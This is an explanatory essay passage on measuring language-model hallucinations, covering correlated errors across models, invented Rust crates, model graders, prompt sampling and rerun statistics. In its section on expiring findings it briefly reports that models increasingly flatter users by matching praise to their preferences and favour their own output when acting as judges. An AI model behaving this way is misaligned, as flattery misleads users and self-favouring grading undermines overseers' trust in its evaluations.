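Researchers more often report the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if their failures are unrelated and 1 if they fail on the same questions. Among 15 of the models in Chen's study, the average correlation on a mix of tests was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. On a harder test, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38, so choosing a model from another company barely reduced the correlation.

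Error correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often three or more models fail together. Suppose three models answer 100 questions, divided into four groups of 25. In the first case, all three models fail on the first group, and each fails alone on a different one of the remaining groups. In the second case, no model fails on the first group, and a different pair fails on each of the remaining groups. Each model gets 50 questions wrong in both cases, and each pair shares 25 failures. But all three fail together on 25 questions in the first case and on none in the second.

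### Subtracting chance agreement

Two models can give the same wrong answer by chance, so a raw agreement rate means little until the chance rate is subtracted. A question with four options has three wrong ones, so two models that choose wrong options at random will agree a third of the time. With ten options they will agree a ninth of the time, and on a yes-or-no question two wrong answers always match.

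An early experiment measured agreement on questions that had no true answer. In *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), one model wrote a multiple-choice question about a made-up concept and marked one of four options as correct. Another model then saw only the question and chose an option. On average, the 13 models chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When the first model wrote a textbook-style paragraph about the concept before the question, the average rose to 86%, although the second model never saw the paragraph.

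The questions contained some clues. In those written after a paragraph, the intended answer was often the longest option, but always choosing the longest would not have reached 86%. The researchers also guessed the answers to 340 questions and did worse than every model. So the models had something in common that helped them recognise the intended answer. This is a weaker result than two models independently inventing the same fact, because the first model supplied the options. The percentages also exclude refusals, and Claude 3 Opus declined more than half of the questions written without a paragraph.

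In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to ordinary test questions, using data from two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford. For each pair of models, they counted how often the wrong answers matched on questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance | Corrected for chance |
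|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% | 34% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% | 40% |

The last column is calculated from their figures as (observed − chance) / (1 − chance), so it is 0% when models agree at the chance rate and 100% when they always agree. The raw rates differ by 18 percentage points, in large part because most of the Hugging Face questions had ten options, while the HELM questions had four.

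On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. More accurate models also agreed more, even after adjusting for shared developer and architecture. On HELM, agreement was about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 have no publicly stated connection, but they gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, so models sold under different brands may not be independent.

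Kim, Garg and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging. Faulty answer keys could also explain part of the pattern, because models that give the correct answer will all be marked wrong for the same response. If the key is wrong for 3% of questions, those questions could make up a tenth of the apparent errors for a model that scores 70%, but a third for a model that scores 91%.

The correction for chance also assumes that every wrong option is equally tempting. Suppose that when two unrelated models both answer a question wrongly, each picks the same tempting option 80% of the time and each of the other two wrong options 10% of the time. They will agree 66% of the time, even if they have learned nothing false in common. They might agree much less on an open question, which doesn't list the tempting option.

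Models that miss the same question often choose the same wrong answer, but not always. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% would have picked the most popular one. The actual share varied by question and was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Both tests were multiple-choice, so neither shows how often models would produce the same false answer without being offered it.

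### Invented Rust packages

Programming tasks are closer to open questions, because the model isn't given a list of wrong names. In the Python and JavaScript study by Spracklen and colleagues, only about a fifth of the invented package names came from more than one model. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) found more overlap for one kind of error in Rust, a language whose packages are called crates. They gave 2,794 tasks to six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus. About 22% of the crates named in the code did not exist, and the rate for individual models ranged from 16% to 27%.

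Many of the false crate names were real names used in the wrong place. For example, "thread" is a module, a named part of Rust's standard library, but the study found code that treated it as a separate crate. About 55% of these misused module names came from more than one model, compared with about 25% of the other false names. The average Jaccard overlap between two models' lists was 0.44 for the module names and 0.16 for the other false names.

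Zheng and colleagues suggest that models share these errors because their training data has the same gaps. Rust is less popular than Python, so models may see too few examples to learn which names are crates and which are modules. Zheng and colleagues also suggest that models apply Python's conventions to Rust, since Python programmers import modules and packages in much the same way.

Both explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test them against simpler ones. The standard library has a limited number of modules, so two models that misuse module names will produce the same false name by chance more often than two that make names up. Some of the overlap may also come from the program that extracted names from the code. Five of the ten most frequent false names are Rust types with an extra "t" in front, such as "tu32" and "thashset". The "t" looks like a misread tab character, and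 such an error could add the same false name to several models' lists.

The other false names give more direct evidence of how models can make the same error. Among those that appeared more than ten times, about 39% exist in another programming language or system. For example, "winuser" is a name from Windows programming, and two models that learned it there could both use it in Rust, where no such crate exists.

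### New versions and old examples

A new version of a model may no longer make an error its predecessor was well known for. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models. They tested 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026, and used the trend to estimate how much of each effect remained by the end of that period. They classed a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

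By that standard, 22 findings (44%) had expired, 17 had weakened, eight persisted and three had strengthened. The expired findings included miscounting letters and inventing references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references in literature reviews written by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented references, though some other models still made them up.

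References may still be unreliable on some subjects. When GPT-5.2-thinking, an older model, answered HalluHard's harder questions without search, its references were often missing or incorrect. Queen and Zou also class invented package names and hallucinations in niche subjects as weakened rather than expired.

Three effects grew stronger: models' preference for their own output when they act as judges, their tendency to match praise to the user's preferences, and their uneven choice of numbers when asked for random ones. The first could make a model less reliable at grading its own hallucinations.

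The weaknesses that disappeared lasted about 16 months on average after publication, according to the Russian journalist Губайловский in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. One, excessive reasoning about simple arithmetic, lasted only a month and a half. The average understates how long weaknesses last in general because it excludes those that persist. About 60% of weaknesses were still noticeable two years after publication.

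An old example shows only what an earlier version did, so someone who cites it against a current model should run the same prompt on that model several times and name the version. Academic sources need the same check, even recent ones. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examines 1,845 publications that compared language models and finds that the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online. If a reader cites such a study a year later, the model it tested is typically more than two years old.

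Readers can easily miss the age of the model when a paper makes claims about AI in general. For example, Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, cites an April 2026 article which reported that doctoral students outperformed "generative AI" on certain exam questions. The article tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and acknowledged this limitation.

Queen and Zou measured kinds of weakness, so their results don't show whether a new version repeats a particular false statement. A new model could invent far fewer references and still repeat a false date from the old one. OpenAI's check for repeats of user-flagged errors comes closer to measuring this, but the published comparison doesn't give the share of old errors that recurred.

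### Asking a second model

Users often check an answer by asking another model. This exposes an error only if the second model doesn't share it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept:

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap expected if the errors are unrelated, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The table applies the formula to one model that accepts 10% of false claims and another that accepts 5%.

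| Correlation | False claims both accept | Better model's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5.0% | 0% |

The two middle correlations come from an experiment with 15 open models. Gorbett and colleagues used small programs called probes to read each model's judgment of a claim from its internal calculations. The average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. The models' written answers had a similar average correlation, 0.25 across all pairs.

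In the experiment, pairing models from different families barely reduced shared errors. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse. These models made so many errors that much of the overlap would be expected by chance. For more accurate models, correlation accounts for more of the overlap. In the table, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts shared errors by nearly a quarter. A second company's model may therefore be a more useful check among frontier models than it was here, provided it is just as accurate.

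Gorbett and colleagues also report that up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in writing were false. Each pair of claims they tested had one true and one false statement, so half of all the claims were false. This share should be much lower in ordinary replies. For example, if 5% of claims were false, and two models both accepted 13% of the false ones and 80% of the true ones, less than 1% of the claims they both accepted would be false.

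Asking each model about the opposite claim can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. If both models accept "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and also accept "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", both must be wrong about one of them. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers. The check misses shared errors when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

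Repeating a question and asking a second model are not fully independent checks, because both may miss some of the same errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) studied errors that models gave consistently across repeated samples, which repeating the question would not reveal. An exploratory comparison found that models from different companies shared these errors more often than chance would predict.

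Checking whether models disagree is more useful than taking a majority vote. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so all of them could have agreed on a wrong answer on at most 1.6%. Unanimous agreement was therefore strong evidence that an answer was correct on that test, although requiring it would also cast doubt on many correct answers.

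Researchers face the same problem when they use one model to grade another. Kim, Garg and colleagues used a strong model's answers as the answer key. This made weaker models look more accurate than they were, because the judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was often larger for models from the same company as the judge. Stronger models looked worse than they were, because the judge rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A grader with verified answers or the source documents doesn't have to rely on its own memory. Similarly, a lawyer who looks up a citation in court records can catch an invented case even if every model accepts it.

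## What a decisive test would need

No study described so far measures both how often a frontier model hallucinates in ordinary use and how often the same false statement recurs. A single experiment could measure both if researchers drew a random sample of ordinary prompts, ran each one several times on a fixed model version, and had people check the grading. The main difficulty is that most graders and many answer keys are wrong more often than a model with an error rate below 1%.

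### Choosing the prompts and fixing the rules

The result will apply only to the population the prompts come from, so the researchers have to specify that population. For example, it might be every request for factual information that people sent to one chatbot in English during one month. Sampling from messages gives heavy users more weight than sampling from users does. A company can draw the sample from its own logs, but outsiders need either access to those logs or volunteers, who may ask unusual questions.

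Researchers would also need to define the unit being counted and what qualifies as an error before the test begins, including how to treat replies that nobody can check. If graders find errors in 0.5% of replies but can't decide about another 3%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 3.5%.

*How Repeated Runs Expose Instability Hidden by a Single Demo* lists what testers should record for each run, including the exact model identifier, the date, the system and user prompts, the sampling settings, any tools and the scoring rules. Testers should use the same settings that users get. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to steady the results, because this changes the behaviour under test.

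Researchers who don't set the number of prompts beforehand can stop when the results suit them. Selective publication has a similar effect. If ten groups each try 300 prompts on a model with a true error rate of 1%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one group will find no errors, and that result may be the one that gets published.

### How many prompts

A model with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of answering 300 independent prompts without an error. Finding no errors in 300 replies therefore supports only the claim that the error rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. The upper limit after n error-free replies is about 3/n, so supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free replies. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a count of zero also depends on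 how thoroughly the investigators looked.

Five errors in 1,000 replies give a rate of 0.5%, with an exact 95% interval of about 0.16% to 1.16%, which doesn't settle whether the true rate is below 1%. The usual textbook formula, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.06% to 0.94%, which wrongly suggests that it is. With no errors, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the rate were known exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. When errors are this rare, the formula can mislead even with 1,000 replies. The Wilson interval, one of the paper's preferred methods, gives 0.21% to 1.17% here.

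The table shows how likely a test is to put the upper 95% limit below 1% if the true rate is 0.5%.

| Prompts | Most errors the test can find and still succeed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 79% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 92% |

A test of 1,000 prompts would therefore fail more often than not, even though the claim was true.

### Why reruns don't count as new prompts

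Running one prompt 300 times without an error shows that the model rarely fails on that prompt. It provides almost no evidence about other prompts, because all 300 runs use the same question, which may be easy.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the effect on programming problems. They gave 16 models 99 problems and ran each problem five times under each of two prompt templates. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same outcome, pass or fail, in all five runs. The median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.744. With R runs per prompt and a correlation of ρ, treating every run as independent understates the variance by a factor of:

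1 + (R − 1)ρ

The design effect here is 1 + 4 × 0.744, or about 4. The 495 runs gave only as much information as about 125 independent runs would, and an interval calculated as if all 495 were independent would be about half as wide as it should be.

Researchers can avoid the mistake by calculating the share of hallucinated runs for each prompt and treating that share as a single observation. The standard error is then the standard deviation of these shares divided by the square root of the number of prompts. If no run contains a hallucination, the cautious upper limit is still 3 divided by the number of prompts, however many times each prompt was run. Researchers also need to group related prompts, such as several questions about the same article. In one of Miller's examples, grouping them made the standard error three times as large.

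New prompts are also a better use of money than reruns for measuring frequency. Ten times as many prompts would narrow the interval by about 68%. In the programming study, unlimited reruns of the existing problems would have narrowed it by 14% for the median model. The main reason to rerun prompts in this experiment is to measure recurrence.

### Correcting for the grader

Suppose 0.5% of replies contain a hallucination, and a grader catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the other replies. Among 10,000 replies, it will flag about 47 of the 50 that contain a hallucination and about 100 of the 9,950 that don't. The measured rate will be about 1.5%, three times the true one.

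A standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, can undo this. Written for failure rates, as in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), it is:

true rate = (flagged share − f) / (c − f)

c is the share of hallucinations that the grader catches, and f is the share of good replies that it wrongly flags. In the example, (1.47% − 1%) / (95% − 1%) gives 0.5%.

Researchers have to estimate c and f by having people check some of the replies. If the grader wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 good replies, f could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The lower value gives a corrected rate of about 1%, and the upper one gives an impossible negative rate. The correction is unstable here because most of the flags are false alarms, so a small error in f can be as large as the rate itself.

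*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that allows for uncertainty in both the test and the human checks. With 10,000 graded replies, plus human checks of 1,000 good replies and 100 bad ones, its variance formula gives a margin of about 0.7 percentage points either way. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from not knowing f precisely, so human checkers should spend most of their time on good replies. Lee and colleagues also recommend a small pilot to decide how to divide the checks.

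The checks must use replies from the model under test. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded biology answers from two other models. The difference c − f was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B, so the grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. In one comparison, assuming a grader was equally accurate on both models' answers made the better model look worse.

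No formula helps if the grader flags nothing, since it may be unable to detect the errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a grader that recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns in customer transactions. It concludes that, without human data, a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate.

A safer design would have people review every flagged reply, only about 150 in the example, to remove the false alarms. They would also check a random sample of the unflagged replies for missed errors. If they found none in 3,000, fewer than about 0.1% of the unflagged replies would contain a hallucination.

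### How accurate graders are

Model graders make many more mistakes than the one in the example, at least on some tasks. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had seven models grade 900 answers that a person had already labelled. The answers came from three small models, and each grader saw a short reference answer. One instruction was to look for anything the reference didn't support, and another was to look for contradictions and false claims. The table combines the results for all 900 answers.

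| Grader | What counts as an error | Good answers wrongly flagged | Hallucinations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Unsupported claims | 76% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | False claims | 15% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Unsupported claims | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | False claims | 11% | 14% |
| GPT-5-mini | Unsupported claims | 51% | 4% |
| GPT-5-mini | False claims | 12% | 16% |

Under the stricter instruction, GPT-5.4 flagged many answers that were right but added a true detail missing from the reference. The choice of definition therefore changed its results far more than most differences between models would. Even at the lowest false-alarm rate in the table, 11%, a model that never hallucinated would appear to do so in about one reply in nine. Some of these false alarms may be real errors that the person missed, and a grader with web search might do better.

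A grader can agree with people on most answers and still make too many errors for this purpose. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers and missed only 0.46% of the wrong ones. Nearly all of its mistakes must have been false alarms, so it flagged more than 4% of the right answers. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) tested a grader on records of AI agents doing industrial tasks. The grader caught 92.2% of the hallucinations that people found, but about a fifth of its flags were false alarms, and that share would be much higher if hallucinations were rare.

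Human graders are very consistent when the task is simple. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators checked replies from 17 models against verified answers. Their agreement was between 0.94 and 0.98, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, the two annotators could consult outside sources, and their agreement was 0.81.

Two people can agree because they both missed the same error. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), annotators reviewed possible errors suggested by a model, which raised the number of confirmed errors from 1,627 to 2,131. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), specialists checked claims from long AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers had hidden claims with known labels among them, most containing planted errors, and the specialists labelled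 only 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly. Accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which the specialists judged evidence from AI agents that disputed the existing labels. This supports having people review a model's objections instead of checking every reply unaided.

### Wrong reference answers

The answer key can be wrong too. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports a check in which another person answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. On inspection, 28 of these exposed a real problem with the question or the key, which gives the estimate of about 3%. Another 13 were the person's own errors, and the other 15 were right. The grader therefore rejected about 1.6% of the right answers, even on short questions designed for easy grading.

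Difficult questions can be faulty more often. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) removed 145 of 1,218 SimpleQA questions, or 12%, after checking for ambiguity and conflicting sources. It had already favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, which are more likely to have a faulty answer key. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean version of the test, removed 338 of 1,501 questions after cross-checking.

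KoSimpleQA also found that the grader was too lenient about abstentions. Some replies declined to answer but invented a reason, such as a lack of clear records. A decisive test would have to count a false reason for abstaining as a hallucination.

### Rerunning every prompt

A decisive test would need to rerun every prompt. Rerunning only the prompts on which the model failed would cost less but undercount its errors. Suppose that a model always fails on 10 prompts, fails 20% of the time on another 100, and never fails on the rest. The first run will find about 30 errors, 10 from the first group and 20 from the second. Rerunning only those 30 prompts will produce about 14 errors, so the model will seem to have improved by half. Rerunning every prompt will produce about 30 again, including about 16 on prompts that the model happened to answer correctly the first time.

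Rerunning only the prompts that failed correctly estimates how often an error seen once is followed by another, provided the researchers leave out the first run. But it misses most of the prompts that fail occasionally. A prompt that fails 20% of the time has an 89% chance of failing at least once in ten runs (1 − 0.8¹⁰), compared with 20% in one. Grader mistakes also distort the results more when researchers rerun only the failures. If two thirds of the flagged replies are false alarms, as in the earlier example, most of the "errors" may not recur because they were never errors.

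In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked open models every question in a four-option general knowledge test ten times. They counted an answer as consistent if it appeared at least nine times. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3.3 70B was consistently wrong on 18% of the questions and inconsistently wrong on 1%, while the smaller Llama 3 8B was consistently wrong on 10% and inconsistently wrong on 29%. The larger model was wrong less often, but almost all of its errors were reproducible. An open-ended test could give a different result.

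### From raw counts to both answers

The remaining quantity is the chance that a false statement, once seen, returns in another run of the same prompt. For each hallucinated reply, researchers count how many of the prompt's other runs contain the same false statement, then add up these matches. With R runs per prompt, the estimate is:

chance of return = matches / (hallucinated replies × (R − 1))

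The table uses invented data for 3,000 prompts, each run ten times. For simplicity, each hallucinated reply contains one false statement, and the grading is perfect.

| Invented result over ten runs | Prompts | Hallucinated replies | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same false answer every time | 5 | 50 | 450 |
| Same false answer five times, right five times | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Five different false answers, right five times | 4 | 20 | 0 |
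| One false answer, right nine times | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Right every time | 2,957 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3,000 | 120 | 530 |

When the same false answer appears in all ten runs, each reply matches the other nine. That gives 90 matches per prompt, or 450 for the five prompts.

The response-level rate is 120 out of 30,000, or 0.4%. The 95% interval, calculated by prompt, is about 0.2% to 0.6%. A more cautious calculation, which treats the errors as 12 prompts that always fail, gives 0.2% to 0.7%. Both intervals support a rate below 1% and rule out one below 0.1%. Treating all 30,000 replies as independent would give 0.33% to 0.47%, which is much too narrow.

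The chance that an error returns is 530 / (120 × 9), or 49%. Its interval is far wider, roughly 28% to 70%, because only 43 prompts produced any errors and five of them produced most of the matches. Measuring recurrence precisely would take many more prompts than showing that the error rate is below 1%.

These data could support two different conclusions, depending on whether one counts prompts or replies. Only five of the 43 prompts that ever failed (12%) have a stable error, so most failures look accidental. But those five prompts produced 50 of the 120 hallucinated replies, and a user who sees one hallucination has about an even chance of seeing it again on the next attempt.

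A test on real data would need a rule for deciding when two false statements are the same, and the grader will make mistakes about this as well. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones. To allow for such mistakes, the study recalculated its corrected result 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random sample of its papers and varying the grader's accuracy within its uncertainty. The same method would work here with prompts in place of papers.

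### What a single transcript proves

A genuine transcript of a hallucination proves that the model produced that false statement at least once under those conditions. It doesn't show how likely the statement was, because people share the transcripts that surprise them. If a million people ask a question and the model gives a particular false answer once in 100,000 runs, about ten of them will see it, and any of the ten could post it. A transcript that leaves out earlier messages, custom instructions or the model version is weaker evidence, because nobody can recreate the conditions.

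A single correct reply proves equally little. After one clean run, the upper 95% limit on the per-prompt probability is 95%.

A failed attempt to reproduce an error therefore doesn't show that the transcript was fake or that the company has fixed the problem. If the model and settings are the same, one failed attempt mainly rules out an error that appears nearly every time. More failed attempts also rule out errors that appear less often.

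| Reruns without the false statement | Upper 95% limit on its chance per run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Five fresh runs are often enough to test whether an error is reproducible on demand, meaning it appears in most runs. If the false statement appears in none of the five, its chance per run is probably below 45%, and if it appears in all five, probably above 55%. If it appears in some but not all, more runs are needed. The original transcript can't count as one of the five, because it is the reason for running the test. The runs must also be independent. Pinhanez and colleagues avoided closed commercial models partly because such services may store and reuse replies, which could make an accidental error look stable.
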